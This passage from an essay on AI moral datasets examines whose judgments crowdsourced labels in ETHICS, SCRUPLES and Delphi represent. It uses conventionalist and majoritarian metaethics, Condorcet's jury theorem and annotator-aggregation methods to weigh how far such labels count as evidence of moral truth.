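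One of its stories suggests what such a norm might look like. A man in an insurance company's uniform knocked on the poster's door, and the poster said "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven commenters who voted blamed the salesman. The forum's norm apparently allows householders to cut off uninvited callers, while the friend seems to follow a different one.

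The forum's norms may not apply to everyone in its stories. If moral demands depend on agreement, as Harman thought, a poster who asks for a verdict has perhaps agreed to the forum's terms, but the other person in the story never asked for one and has not agreed. Yet in one part of SCRUPLES, 54.4% of the individual verdicts blame the other person, and only 29.8% blame the poster.

Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a post, partly to make the judgments more independent of one another. Independence matters if votes are evidence of a moral fact. Someone who wants to learn the forum's norms has less reason to worry about influence among commenters, because that influence is how they come to share norms.

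### Norms as mutual expectations

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems. Roughly, a group has a convention of driving on the left if its members all do so, expect each other to, and prefer to provided that the others do, whether or not they think the left is the better side. These three conditions must also be common knowledge among them.

Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) gives a related account of social norms, which often require people to act against their immediate interests. A norm exists only if enough members of a group know the rule and are willing to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they do not. Here too, members need not privately approve of the rule.

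A count of private opinions can therefore miss a norm. In the town described earlier, 40% of residents disapprove of divorce, but 70% assume their neighbours do. Suppose unhappy couples stay together because they expect people to shun them if they separate. The town then has a norm against divorce on Bicchieri's account, even though most residents don't object to divorce. If a researcher asked 101 randomly chosen residents for their own opinion, the majority would say "not wrong" about 98% of the time, and even more often in a larger sample.

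Counting opinions can also suggest a norm where there is none. In an office, 80% of the staff might privately think it wrong to answer email during meetings, while each of them assumes that nobody else minds. Everyone answers email, and nobody expects anyone to stop. A survey would find a large majority against the practice, even though no norm forbids it.

These accounts help with Pojman's question about size. A norm holds among the people who share the expectations, however many there are, and a researcher can find out who they are. The killer and his friends might have a norm of praising murder among themselves. Their victims did not share those expectations, so a conventionalist would need a further argument to show that the norm applies to how the group treats outsiders.

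Some conventionalists can't rely on Bicchieri, however, because she distinguishes social norms from moral rules, which people are willing to follow whatever others do. Someone who accepts that distinction could say that the divorce norm is only social pressure and that the town's morality is what its people sincerely believe, in which case a survey of private opinions would be the better method. Benedict, who equated morality with socially approved habits, left less room for this distinction. A dataset maker who adopts the conventionalist reading has to decide which kind of norm makes an act wrong before choosing what to ask annotators.

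### Informants and voters

If shared expectations make the norm, the best annotators are people who know those expectations. Linguists can learn a great deal about how a language forms its plurals from a few fluent speakers, without putting the question to a vote. In the town, a priest, a divorce lawyer and a hairdresser would all know what happens to people who leave their spouses, whatever their own views. If each of them reports the town's norms correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of the three will be right about 97% of the time.

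The question also has to change. An informant can say what people would do if they heard about a divorce, when this last happened, and whether the answer depends on who left whom. ETHICS writers were told to imagine their relatives reading a scenario, which comes close to asking for a report of such norms. The instruction would be more useful here if the dataset also recorded where the relatives live.

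Relying on informants also carries risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Relativism* reports the objection that calling a belief representative of a culture gives some members' opinions authority over others' and overlooks internal conflict and change. For example, a village headman may describe the norms that suit him, while his daughter might report that the young people stopped observing half of them years ago.

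Choosing informants with different positions and interests reduces this risk. It also makes their agreement more informative, since the headman and the daughter have little reason to invent the same rule. If they contradict each other about divorce, the village may have two communities with different norms, or a norm that is breaking down. A dataset should then record that there is no settled norm, because a majority vote among the informants would hide their disagreement.

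A vote among ordinary members is still a reasonable shortcut when opinions and expectations coincide, as they probably do for stealing from a neighbour. Most people disapprove of it, know that others disapprove and expect trouble if caught. Opinions and expectations are most likely to differ on subjects that people avoid discussing openly, such as sex, divorce or religious doubt.

### Majoritarianism and the boundary problem

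Instead of looking for norms, a conventionalist might say that the majority's opinion is what makes an act wrong. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann distinguish this position, majoritarianism, from conventionalism in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), a defence of majority voting. *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* (Schamberger 2021) quotes and discusses their definitions. In conventionalism, moral facts consist of what people in a community "generally take a critical reflective attitude towards", which Schamberger reads as requiring a fairly broad consensus. In majoritarianism, members of the community have different values, and a decision is correct if it fits the values of "the larger segment of the community".

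Conventionalism and majoritarianism treat divided communities differently. In the Pew survey, 52% of Americans said that viewing pornography is wrong. A conventionalist should conclude that the United States has no settled norm on this and leave the item unlabeled, while a majoritarian can label it "wrong". Keeping the most common answer therefore fits majoritarianism better, while filtering items by agreement is closer to the conventionalist's demand for consensus.

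But Goodin and Spiekermann's reason for siding with the majority does not carry over easily to moral labels. They discuss cases where a community has to adopt one alternative for everyone, such as a law, and they add limits to protect people from a tyrannical majority. Americans do not have to adopt a common answer to whether one man's viewing of pornography last night was wrong. A company that releases a single chatbot for a whole country may have to choose one way for it to respond. That could justify following the majority's wishes about the chatbot without showing that the majority is right about the man. Schamberger also doubts that voters meet the conditions on which arguments for the wisdom of majorities depend.

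Majoritarianism makes the choice of community even more important, because a small change in who votes can reverse the verdict. Canadians (48%) and people in the UK (44%) condemn pornography slightly less often than Americans. If a researcher recruits equal numbers of random adults from the three countries, the expected share who call it wrong is 48%, so the majority label will tend to be "not wrong". If the researcher weights the countries by population, the share is about 50%, which is too close to call. Under majoritarianism, then, an American who watches pornography has done something wrong if only Americans vote, but probably hasn't if the three countries have equal weight.

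Political theorists call this difficulty the boundary problem, as Frederick Whelan did in 1983. In a democracy, a people decides by voting, but a vote cannot settle who belongs to the people. Suppose Americans, Canadians and Britons were to vote on whether they count as one community. A majority of Americans might vote no, while a majority of the three populations combined might vote yes. Choosing which result to accept requires already knowing who was entitled to vote, and a further vote on that question would face the same difficulty.

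One common proposal is to include everyone whom a decision affects. Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken strictly, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Another proposal is to include only those who have to obey the result, which works for a country's laws but gives no obvious answer for a moral label. Both proposals are moral principles about who deserves a say. A majoritarian who accepts either one has to explain what makes it true without appealing to the majority's approval, because the principle is needed to identify the majority.

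A consistent majoritarian could say that pornography is wrong for Americans and not wrong for the three countries taken together. That avoids the circle by giving up a single correct verdict, much as Park's reply does. The majoritarian could also start from existing national borders, as democracies usually do. Borders at least have a history and a body of law behind them, but a dataset's annotator pool depends on which countries the researchers allow to take the task, and they can change the list before the next batch of items.

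## Evidential claims: which judges are reliable

On the evidential reading, a researcher doesn't have to decide which community an annotator or a drinker belongs to, because if drinking a beer with dinner is wrong, it is wrong whatever Americans or Indians think of it. The researcher needs annotators who tend to get such questions right, and they don't have to represent any population. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know whether a scan shows a tumour asks a few radiologists, and it doesn't matter that they are better educated than the hospital's patients.

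A radiologist's track record can be checked against whether surgeons later find a tumour, but there is no comparable way to check a moral annotator's. The case for trusting a majority label therefore depends on general arguments about when groups are reliable. The best known of these is Condorcet's jury theorem, which is more than two centuries old.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group that votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. In its simplest form, it assumes that the judges are independent and that each has the same probability, greater than one half, of answering correctly. Schamberger adds that they must vote sincerely, for the answer they believe to be correct. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next (from three judges to five, for example)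 and approaches certainty.

If judges vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority of five judges is right 59% of the time, the majority of 101 about 84%, and the majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a population in which 55% hold a view. A survey researcher can estimate that 55% by asking more people, but this does not reveal how often judges are right.

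If competence is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. With competence of 0.45, the majority is right 41% of the time with five judges and about 16% of the time with 101. Schamberger reports a dispute over how likely competence is to fall below one half. Goodin and Spiekermann, who defend majority voting, find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than chance, since even a little relevant information should help. The philosopher David Estlund replies that systematic prejudices such as racism or sexism can have this effect. His point applies especially to moral labels. In a town where most people despise a minority, the residents would probably do worse than chance at labeling "I refused to rent my flat to one of them."

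### One label and Bayes' rule

The theorem describes how often a majority is right over many questions. To judge a single item from its votes, we need Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with how likely the answer was beforehand.

Suppose "wrong" and "not wrong" start out equally likely, and five independent judges each have a 0.6 probability of being correct. Four vote "wrong" and one votes "not wrong". The probability of these particular votes is 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.0518 if the act is wrong and 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.0154 if it isn't. The votes are therefore 3.375 times as likely if the act is wrong, which raises the probability that it is wrong from 0.5 to 3.375 / 4.375, or about 0.77.

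That is a modest gain for an item that has passed a four-of-five filter, and it depends heavily on the assumed competence. With competence of 0.9, the same four-to-one vote raises the probability to 0.999. With 0.5, the vote leaves the probability unchanged, and with 0.4, the probability falls to 0.23. The starting odds matter too. If only a fifth of acts like this one are wrong, a four-to-one vote for "wrong" by judges with competence of 0.6 raises the probability to just 0.46.

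This calculation depends only on the margin, so a vote of 53 to 50 would be as good as a vote of 4 to 1. Few people would accept that in practice, and rightly, because judges with competence of 0.6 seldom split as evenly as 53 to 50. Such a split is a sign that their competence on the item is closer to one half.

A single figure for competence also doesn't show whether annotators tend to be harsh. Suppose annotators condemn 90% of the acts that are wrong but also 60% of the acts that are not. If half the items are wrong, they are right 65% of the time, more often than the judges above. Yet four votes to one for "wrong" from these annotators raise the probability only from 0.5 to 0.56, because they so often condemn acts that are not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* therefore states a stricter condition: a juror must be right more often than not both when the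 defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. These annotators fail the second part, and a majority vote of a thousand of them would condemn nearly every act that is not wrong.

All of this assumes that the judges are independent. Five independent judges with competence of 0.6 who all vote "wrong" raise the probability that this answer is correct to 0.88. If all five repeat one source that is right 60% of the time, such as a preacher or chatbot, the probability is only 0.60, because they amount to one vote. If four repeat that source and the fifth, who is equally reliable and judged alone, disagrees, the two opinions cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5, even though the label records that four out of five agreed.

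### Shared errors in a uniform pool

Annotators are not independent just because they never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) explain why in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. They imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists still read the same misleading bank figures and rely on the same theories. If the weather gives them all headaches, that may affect their forecasts too. When one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong as well.

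Moral annotators' judgments have common causes. The annotators all read the same sentence, which may leave out the fact that matters. Workers from one country have often learned the same moral lessons at school, in church or from television. Annotators who follow the same detailed instructions may all repeat the opinion of the person who wrote them.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's remedy is to hold the common causes fixed. Given the particular evidence, theories and weather, the economists' remaining errors are independent of one another. But this requires assessing competence separately for each kind of problem, and people who do well on average may do badly on some kinds. In one of their examples, half the problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. A single voter is right 74% of the time, the majority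 among 101 voters about 71%, and the majority among 10,001 voters only about 51%, because the majority in a large group nearly always gets the difficult problems wrong.

They prove a more encouraging theorem for voters who are more often competent than incompetent. The theorem requires a competence of 0.6 to be at least as common across problems as a competence of 0.4, and likewise for every other pair of values equally far above and below 0.5. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the share of problems that are easy plus half the share on which voters do no better than a coin.

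Applied to moral labels, this shows how much accuracy a uniform pool loses. Suppose annotators from one community each have a 0.9 chance of being right on 80% of items, but only a 0.1 chance on the other 20%, where their upbringing misleads them. In a second pool, each annotator comes from a different community. Each of these communities also misleads its members about 20% of items, but which items varies independently between communities. The table shows how often the majority is right in each pool.

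| Annotators | One | Five | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from one community | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| Each from a different community | 74% | 89% | Almost 100% |

Individual annotators are equally reliable in both rows, but the agreement filter works much better when they come from different communities. Among items on which at least four of five annotators agree, about 20% of the labels are false if the annotators come from one community and about 3% if they come from five. In a single-community pool, the misled annotators agree with one another as firmly as the others do, so the filter removes none of their shared mistakes.

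These figures are the best case for diversity, because real communities trade, intermarry and read one another's books, which makes their errors less independent. Mixing communities also can't remove an error they all share. If everyone alive is misled about the same 15% of moral questions, no panel will be right about more than 85%. When judges are wrong more often than right, diversity makes the majority less reliable. If a hundred annotators are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority will be wrong more often when their errors are independent than when their errors share a cause.

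Demographic variety among judges does not show that their errors are independent either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the helpful kind of diversity is in people's information, perspectives and ways of reasoning. A retired nurse and a male student may differ in every recorded trait yet have learned their views on animals from the same culture.

Discussion can help where variety alone does not. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that their theorem removes most of the worry, shared by many writers, that deliberation destroys independence. If talking helps people see what they had missed, it turns difficult problems into easy ones and raises the limit on the group's accuracy. Annotators on a crowdwork platform usually can't talk to each other. Someone who has kept chickens and knows how a crowded shed affects them casts one vote and can't explain this to the other four annotators.

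One danger of discussion is that people may simply go along with the group. Hill and Garner, in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, doubt that public moral declarations are independent enough for the theorem to apply. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, in which people were wrong 1% of the time when judging alone and 37% of the time when several actors gave the same wrong answer first. A later review found that conformity was no weaker when the group would not learn a participant's answer, which suggests that many people who conform come to believe what the group says.

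Hill and Garner also cite evidence that people hide their opinions. In a survey by Alexander Janus, 26% of American liberals said they wanted to restrict immigration when asked directly, while an indirect method put the share at 71%. People who hide their views this way answer neither sincerely nor independently. Crowdworkers who can't see one another's votes face less social pressure during the task, though such pressure may have shaped their views beforehand. The Reddit users whose votes label the long ETHICS stories were much more exposed because they could see earlier verdicts before voting, so a lead of 95% may partly reflect which comment came first.

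### Two pools with opposite majorities

Schamberger uses international disagreement to argue that the theorem's conditions often fail. If moral facts do not depend on opinion, as moral realists think, they should be the same in different countries and should not change with each election. If legislators were independent, sincere and right 55% of the time on average, the majority in a parliament of 600 would be right more than 99% of the time, so two such parliaments would hardly ever disagree. But some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused. Schamberger concludes that if realism is true, we can't assume that democracies in general meet the theorem's conditions.

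This is half of a dilemma for people who defend democracy with the theorem. If they give up realism for conventionalism or majoritarianism, the correct answer becomes fairly easy for legislators to find, for example from opinion polls. But many legislators vote by conscience, party or their idea of the national interest, so they aren't trying to give that answer. The same is true of annotators who follow an instruction to state their own view, if a researcher later treats their votes as reports of local norms.

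The realist half applies directly to annotators. In Pew's surveys, 76% of Indians and 16% of Americans condemned drinking alcohol. If drinking is wrong, only 16% of Americans judged it correctly; if it isn't, at most 24% of Indians did. Either way, one of the two populations did much worse than chance, and the votes don't show which. Combining the two pools wouldn't help, because the result would depend on how many people the researcher recruited from each.

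Small panels give much weaker grounds for this argument, since their majorities often differ by chance. Even two panels of 101 independent judges with competence of 0.55 reach opposite majorities about a quarter of the time. So when two pools give opposite labels in a typical dataset, this does not prove that either pool is incompetent. Opposite majorities in two national surveys are very hard to explain by chance.

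A realist could reply that the moral facts depend on circumstances. Lying is usually wrong but may be right when it saves a life. Legalising same-sex marriage might be a mistake in a country where it would provoke a violent backlash and correct elsewhere. Schamberger accepts that circumstances matter but doubts that they explain much. Schamberger imagines British and American legislators permanently swapping countries and seats. The British legislators would probably spend more on health care and cut prison sentences in the US, even though they now faced American circumstances.

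Dataset makers could run a version of this exchange. They could replace "I drank a beer with dinner" with a description of a woman in Ohio who drank one beer at home, alone, and did not drive afterwards, and give the same text to Indian and American annotators. If the majorities then agreed, the earlier disagreement probably came from annotators imagining different circumstances. If they still disagreed, at least one majority would be mistaken about the same act.

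Another reply is that people may be competent only on some topics. Schamberger does not deny that most politicians everywhere vote correctly on certain subjects, and cites the abolition of slavery and freedom of religion as decisions we have good reason to think correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem strengthens this reply. If two populations are each misled on a fifth of all questions, independently of each other, their majorities will disagree on 32% of them, although each is right on 80%. Two populations can therefore disagree often and still both have good general records. But on each disputed question one majority is wrong, and we can't tell which from their records, because they are equally good.

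Some realists hope that majorities will converge on the truth over time, but the evidence is mixed. Schamberger noted in 2021 that a growing number of countries allowed same-sex marriage and that no parliament had reversed its own decision to do so. But economic and social policy swings with changes of government, and convergence is not always progress. Many Western countries have converged on tighter limits on asylum, which Schamberger suspects most political philosophers would call a decline. Pew's figures on divorce don't fit a simple pattern of convergence either, since disapproval fell in Kenya but rose in India.

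The reply about topics seems to me the most useful of these, but it doesn't explain how to recognise a topic on which people are competent. To trust one pool over another on a disputed question, a researcher needs some sign of reliability other than their verdicts.

### Rawls's competent judges

The philosopher John Rawls proposed signs of a reliable moral judge in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951). His competent moral judge has at least normal intelligence, knows how the world ordinarily works and knows the facts of the case. The judge is also reasonable, which for Rawls includes looking for reasons on both sides, staying open to new evidence and allowing for one's own prejudices. Finally, the judge has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from direct experience where possible and otherwise from imagination.

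None of these traits is a moral opinion. Rawls wanted to test ethical principles against the views of competent judges, and the test would be circular if judges had to accept the right principles to count as competent. He also warned against defining competence by race, class or group membership, which he considered a mark of ideology. A rule that only Americans may label a dataset therefore needs another justification, such as their command of English.

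Rawls thought that even good judges could judge badly under bad conditions, so he also restricted which judgments count. The judge must not stand to gain or lose by the verdict. The case must involve a real conflict of interests and should preferably be of a familiar kind. A careful inquiry must come first, and everyone concerned must have a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain, must not apply a principle mechanically, and must reach a verdict that competent judges at other times and places have also reached in similar cases.

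Short ETHICS items meet few of these conditions. The annotators have nothing to gain from the act described, and the situations are mostly familiar. But the cases are invented, annotators can't learn any facts beyond the sentence or two they are given, and a four-of-five vote shows agreement only among people on one platform at one time. The Reddit stories have the advantage of usually describing real conflicts, but only one party tells each story, and the same readers might have sided with the other party if that person had written the post.

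Rawls gave reasons for his criteria but no evidence that people who meet them get more moral questions right, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect it directly. The criteria do have indirect support. Ignorance of the facts and a personal stake in the outcome make judgments worse in every field where we can check, and they probably do so in ethics too. A dataset maker could apply some of the criteria cheaply by testing whether annotators understood the story, asking how certain they are, and letting them say that they need more information.

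### Philosophers, people affected and unlike groups

Choosing better judges can matter more than having more of them. If a judge who is right 80% of the time is joined by two who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because the weaker pair can outvote the stronger judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. It also reports Estlund's reply that we can't identify the more competent people beyond reasonable doubt. His concern is partly fairness, since people shut out of an election could object to being ruled by others. Nobody has a comparable right to label a dataset, so only his doubt about identifying the more competent people applies here.

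Moral philosophers are an obvious choice because they are trained to notice inconsistencies and relevant distinctions, and have thought about many of the questions before. But they have read many of the same books and often studied at the same few universities, so their errors have common causes. Some of them also judge by applying a theory. If five utilitarians agree that one may push a man off a bridge to save five others, they are in effect casting a single vote for utilitarianism. Rawls's last restriction would exclude judgments reached this way.

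The evidence on philosophers' reliability is not encouraging. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people read cases like this one changed the judgments of professional philosophers, including ethics specialists, about as much as other people's. Schamberger observes that eminent philosophers persistently disagree about questions such as the distribution of wealth. They therefore can't all be reliable on those questions. I still expect philosophers to do better than a random panel when the hard part is following an argument, but not when it is knowing what something is like for the people involved.

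People affected by an act often know what it does to people in their position. A wheelchair user can explain what happens when someone takes the accessible parking space "for just five minutes", which a driver may never have considered. Rawls's requirement of sympathetic knowledge favours including such people, but his ban on personal stakes counts against including anyone who would gain from the verdict. A researcher can meet both requirements by recruiting wheelchair users who have no connection to the particular car park. Where everyone with the relevant experience has a stake, they can instead serve as witnesses whose accounts the annotators read before voting.

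The remaining option is to look for agreement between groups that are likely to make different mistakes. If two large panels come from communities that are each misled about 20% of items, independently of each other, they will give the same answer to 68% of the items, and about 94% of those answers will be correct, compared with 80% for either panel alone. The other 32% of items will get no label. Rawls required agreement across times and places for a similar reason, since he thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment about which competent people disagree.

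Agreement between groups is weakest as evidence when they all share the same interest. People in nearly every society eat animals or use them for work, so if most societies approve of some way of treating animals, this may show only that it is convenient for humans. Agreement about harms to people not yet born is weak evidence for the same reason, since none of them can be on any panel. Agreement is much better evidence when some of the groups judge against their own interest. If both landlords and tenants say that a landlord acted wrongly, self-interest can explain only the tenants' verdict.

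Of these options, agreement between unlike groups seems to me the best general test, with Rawls's conditions used to decide whose agreement should count. This test won't settle disputes over alcohol or abortion, because the groups disagree about them.

### Scoring annotators by agreement

Many researchers estimate annotators' reliability from the votes themselves. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often clinicians make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answer. Toloka's documentation, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, describes a program that applies the method to crowdsourced labels. The program alternates between estimating the probability of each true label from the workers' answers and error rates, and estimating the error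 rates from the answers and those probabilities. Such programs usually start from the plain vote.

This method works well against careless annotators. If three annotators read the items and four click at random, the three will agree with one another far more often than they would by chance, so the method will give their votes more weight, even on items where the random votes happen to form a majority.

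The method can go badly wrong when people disagree systematically. Suppose ten annotators label 100 items, 20 of which concern the treatment of animals. All ten agree on the other 80. On the 20 animal items, seven always answer "not wrong" and three always answer "wrong". Measured against the majority labels, the seven have a perfect score and the three have 20 mistakes. The next round gives the three less weight on these items, which raises the estimated probability that the seven are right, and further rounds reinforce the result. If the treatment of the animals was in fact wrong, the method has rated the three most accurate annotators as the least accurate.

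The method uses agreement with the majority as evidence of competence, then uses competence as the reason to trust the majority. It avoids circularity only by assuming that annotators err independently, given the true label. Seven people with the same upbringing violate that assumption. The same objection applies to the vetting program for the SCRUPLES pairs, which also scored workers by agreement.

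Votes alone, however many are collected, also cannot show whether annotators are usually right or usually wrong. Any set of yes-or-no votes that fits annotators who are right 80% of the time fits annotators who are wrong 80% of the time equally well, if every estimated label is reversed. Users of the method rule out the second possibility by assuming that most annotators do better than chance. That assumption is safe for patients' records, where a laboratory test can sometimes confirm it, but for moral questions it is what a defender of the evidential reading has to establish.

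Researchers can use test items with known answers to check annotators' reliability without circular reasoning, but only if the answers come from outside the annotator pool. They could use cases that very different societies have long agreed on, such as torturing a child for fun. Annotators who miss those are careless or very unusual. Getting them right is only weak evidence of competence on the treatment of animals, because competence on easy problems doesn't carry over to difficult ones.

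### LaCroix and Luccioni's objection

All these methods assume that there is a correct answer to find. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that makers of moral benchmarks take this for granted, and also assume that we have access to the answer. They accept that one could build a benchmark of social conventions, but say it would be a proxy for ethics. They compare moral benchmarks with a program that recognises pictures of unicorns. Unicorns don't exist, but pictures of them do, and people agree on what the pictures show, so a picture can have an accurate label. They argue that if there are no moral facts, no data about morality can be accurate in that way.

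They conclude that ethics cannot be benchmarked, and add a separate argument aimed at people who do believe in moral facts. An AI system may encounter endlessly many situations, and no dataset can contain all the rare ones, some of which have serious consequences.

The second argument is a good reason not to assume that a system with a high score will behave well everywhere. It does not show that any label is false, or that a test can't measure how well a system judges the kinds of cases included in the test. Driving tests are useful even though they leave out most of what can happen on a road.

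The claim that benchmarks presuppose moral realism is also too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the jury theorem requires only a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote itself. A constructivist, who thinks moral facts are in some way produced by human agreement or reasoning, can accept this as long as the agreement or reasoning came before the vote. For example, someone who thinks an act is wrong if fully informed and impartial people would condemn it can treat five crowdworkers' answers as fallible evidence of what such people would say.

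The point about access still holds. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that nobody may simply assume access to moral facts, and such facts would not help a dataset maker whose annotators were bad at detecting them. Reliable annotators and annotators who shared a prejudice could both produce the usual evidence for a label, a high rate of agreement in one pool. Anyone who calls a match with the label "correct" in this sense needs a reason to think that the annotators are more likely than not to judge that kind of item correctly, and that they do not all make the same errors.

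The calculation can also include doubt about whether there are moral facts. Suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that there are, and otherwise accepts error theory, on which nothing is wrong. Four of five independent judges, each with competence 0.6, vote that an act is wrong. For this person, the act is then 77% likely to be wrong if there are moral facts, and so about 46% likely to be wrong overall.

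## How dataset papers move from annotators to "humans"

Every crowdsourced moral label comes from particular people answering a particular question. Dataset papers usually identify those people, at least roughly, in the methods section, but often call them "people" or "humans" in the title and abstract.

### Wide titles and narrow methods

Hendrycks and colleagues put "shared human values" in the title of the ETHICS paper, and in the abstract they say models have some ability to predict "basic human ethical judgements". In the methods section they limit the data to English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and in an appendix they acknowledge that "most examples were collected from Western countries". They don't hide these limits, but someone who reads only the abstract won't learn whose judgments the models were predicting.

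The wording also shifts within single passages. In the utilitarianism part, workers ranked scenarios from the perspective of a typical American, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe the test as agreement with "human preferences" in one paragraph and as a match with "the true ordering" in another. For justice and duties, they asked GPT-3, an early large language model, whether "most people" would find a statement reasonable. A model that gave the answers of most of the world's people would have lost points wherever those people differ from the workers who labelled the data.

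The Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, follows the same pattern. In the introduction, the Delphi team describes the model as predicting "people's ethical judgments", and one of its tasks is to predict whether "general society" agrees with a moral statement. In the limitations section, the team makes the much narrower claim that Delphi mainly reflects "the moral compass and social expectations" of the United States in the 21st century. For example, Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although it is customarily considered unclean there. In one footnote, the team first attributes the judgments to "the crowdworkers" and then presents the dataset as "representative of people's morality and ethics".

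Researchers who published moral benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 are often more careful about what they call the labels than about whose labels they are. Kim and Flanigan call the ETHICS labels "benchmark-defined normative references", which makes clear that a benchmark set the standard but doesn't identify who answered the questions. Kumar and Jurgens acknowledge that their participants chose to be on one platform, yet they word their findings as facts about Arabic, Hindi or Russian speakers. Machidon and colleagues are careful about both what they call the labels and whose they are.

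### Generic plurals and "ground truth"

"People think lying is wrong" doesn't specify which people or how many. Linguists call a sentence like this a generic. In experiments published in 2010, Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman told participants about invented animals. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" after learning that only some lorches had them. Other participants, given only the sentence, assumed that nearly all lorches did. A writer with modest evidence can therefore use a generic and leave readers believing a much stronger claim.

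Generics are common in psychology, which has long studied moral judgment with small samples. For *Generic language in scientific communication* (2019), Jasmine DeJesus and co-authors examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% used at least one generic to describe results. Readers rated findings as more important when the wording was generic, which gives researchers a reason to write that way. In 2023, Uwe Peters and Olivier Lemeire reviewed 171 studies in experimental philosophy, which surveys people about philosophical questions, including moral ones. Most of the studies tested only Western participants but generalised beyond them without justification. The studies with broader conclusions did not have larger or more varied samples, but other researchers cited them more.

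Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan explained in 2010 why this matters. They called the usual participants WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cited Jeffrey Arnett, who found that 96% of the participants in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. They also showed that such participants are often unusual, even in how they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equally long lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Americans were among the most susceptible to it, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly noticed any difference. Some findings may hold across societies, but researchers who sample only one society can't tell which ones do.

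Dataset papers turn the annotators' answers into an answer key, which psychology papers usually don't do. In machine learning, "ground truth" means whatever answer a prediction is scored against. Specialists know that this answer may be wrong, but on moral questions it is easy to take the phrase literally.

The Delphi team reports that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". This figure is the average of two evaluations (91.2% and 94.3%) in which people rated Delphi's written answers. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of the first version of the Delphi paper, three Mechanical Turk workers rated each answer, and it counted as correct if at least two of them found it plausible.

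### One label's route into Delphi

A label can also change meaning when another team reuses it. The short ETHICS item "I used the food with permission" is labeled "not wrong", which means only that at least four of five workers thought the action was not clearly wrong.

The Delphi team then added the short ETHICS items to Delphi's training data. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* states that the new collection inherits the crowdworkers' judgments "as is". But Delphi had to answer in words, so the team replaced the original labels with phrases from a handwritten list. The food item's label became "It's good". The team also added a version that asks whether using the food with permission is "a good behavior".

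The five workers had not answered that question. Tying one's shoelaces is not clearly wrong either, but few people would call it morally good. Other items may have received milder phrases from the list. The team's two-way accuracy score would not have shown the change, because it counts good actions and merely permitted ones as one class.

The Delphi team also left the annotators' three countries out of its description of ETHICS, though it mentions that the items avoid divisive topics. Its table of annotator demographics lists "N/A" for ETHICS, although Hendrycks and colleagues had named the countries in their methods section. The team then added the two versions of each ETHICS item to a collection of about 1.67 million examples, which it calls a "moral textbook" for machines. The ETHICS items make up little more than 1% of the collection.

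Later in the same paper, the team trained Delphi on 100 more examples from each part of ETHICS and tested it on the rest. Delphi did better than two similar models without its moral training, and the team concluded that it had learned to transfer "common patterns of human ethics". But Delphi had already trained on the short commonsense items, so its success on the commonsense part may show only that workers on one project, with one set of instructions, judge alike.

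### The dispute over Delphi

Zeerak Talat and co-authors wrote *A Word on Machine Ethics* in November 2021, a month after the first Delphi paper appeared. They counted 16 uses of "diverse" in that paper and asked what the word could mean. It might describe the annotators' moral views, their backgrounds, or the range of situations in the data.

They found little evidence for any of these. As far as the paper shows, nobody had asked the workers about their moral attitudes. The available demographic figures pointed to a mostly white, North American pool. The data combined five earlier datasets, which gave it some variety of content, but all five relied on Reddit to some extent, and the Delphi team had not measured the variety. The team had also written that the judgments came from workers "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background", but a pool open to workers of any age may still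 contain only young ones.

The second criticism is that Delphi moves from describing moral judgments to prescribing conduct. The Delphi team called its model descriptive because it learned from people's actual judgments. Talat and co-authors reply that a list of judgments may be descriptive, but a system that returns "It's bad" for a new situation is giving a verdict on how people ought to act. They add that varied judgments are useful in a survey of opinion but a problem in a system of verdicts, because conflicting verdicts can't all guide the same action.

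Talat and co-authors also object to treating the average opinion as the correct one, and call the result "populism without democracy". In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average guess at an ox's weight came very close to the truth, which could be checked by weighing the ox. Morality has no comparable check, and they think it a category error to treat it the same way. They point out that most people in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, and that a model trained on those people's judgments could reproduce the prejudice. Moral views have also improved because dissenters argued with majorities, which nobody can do with an average.

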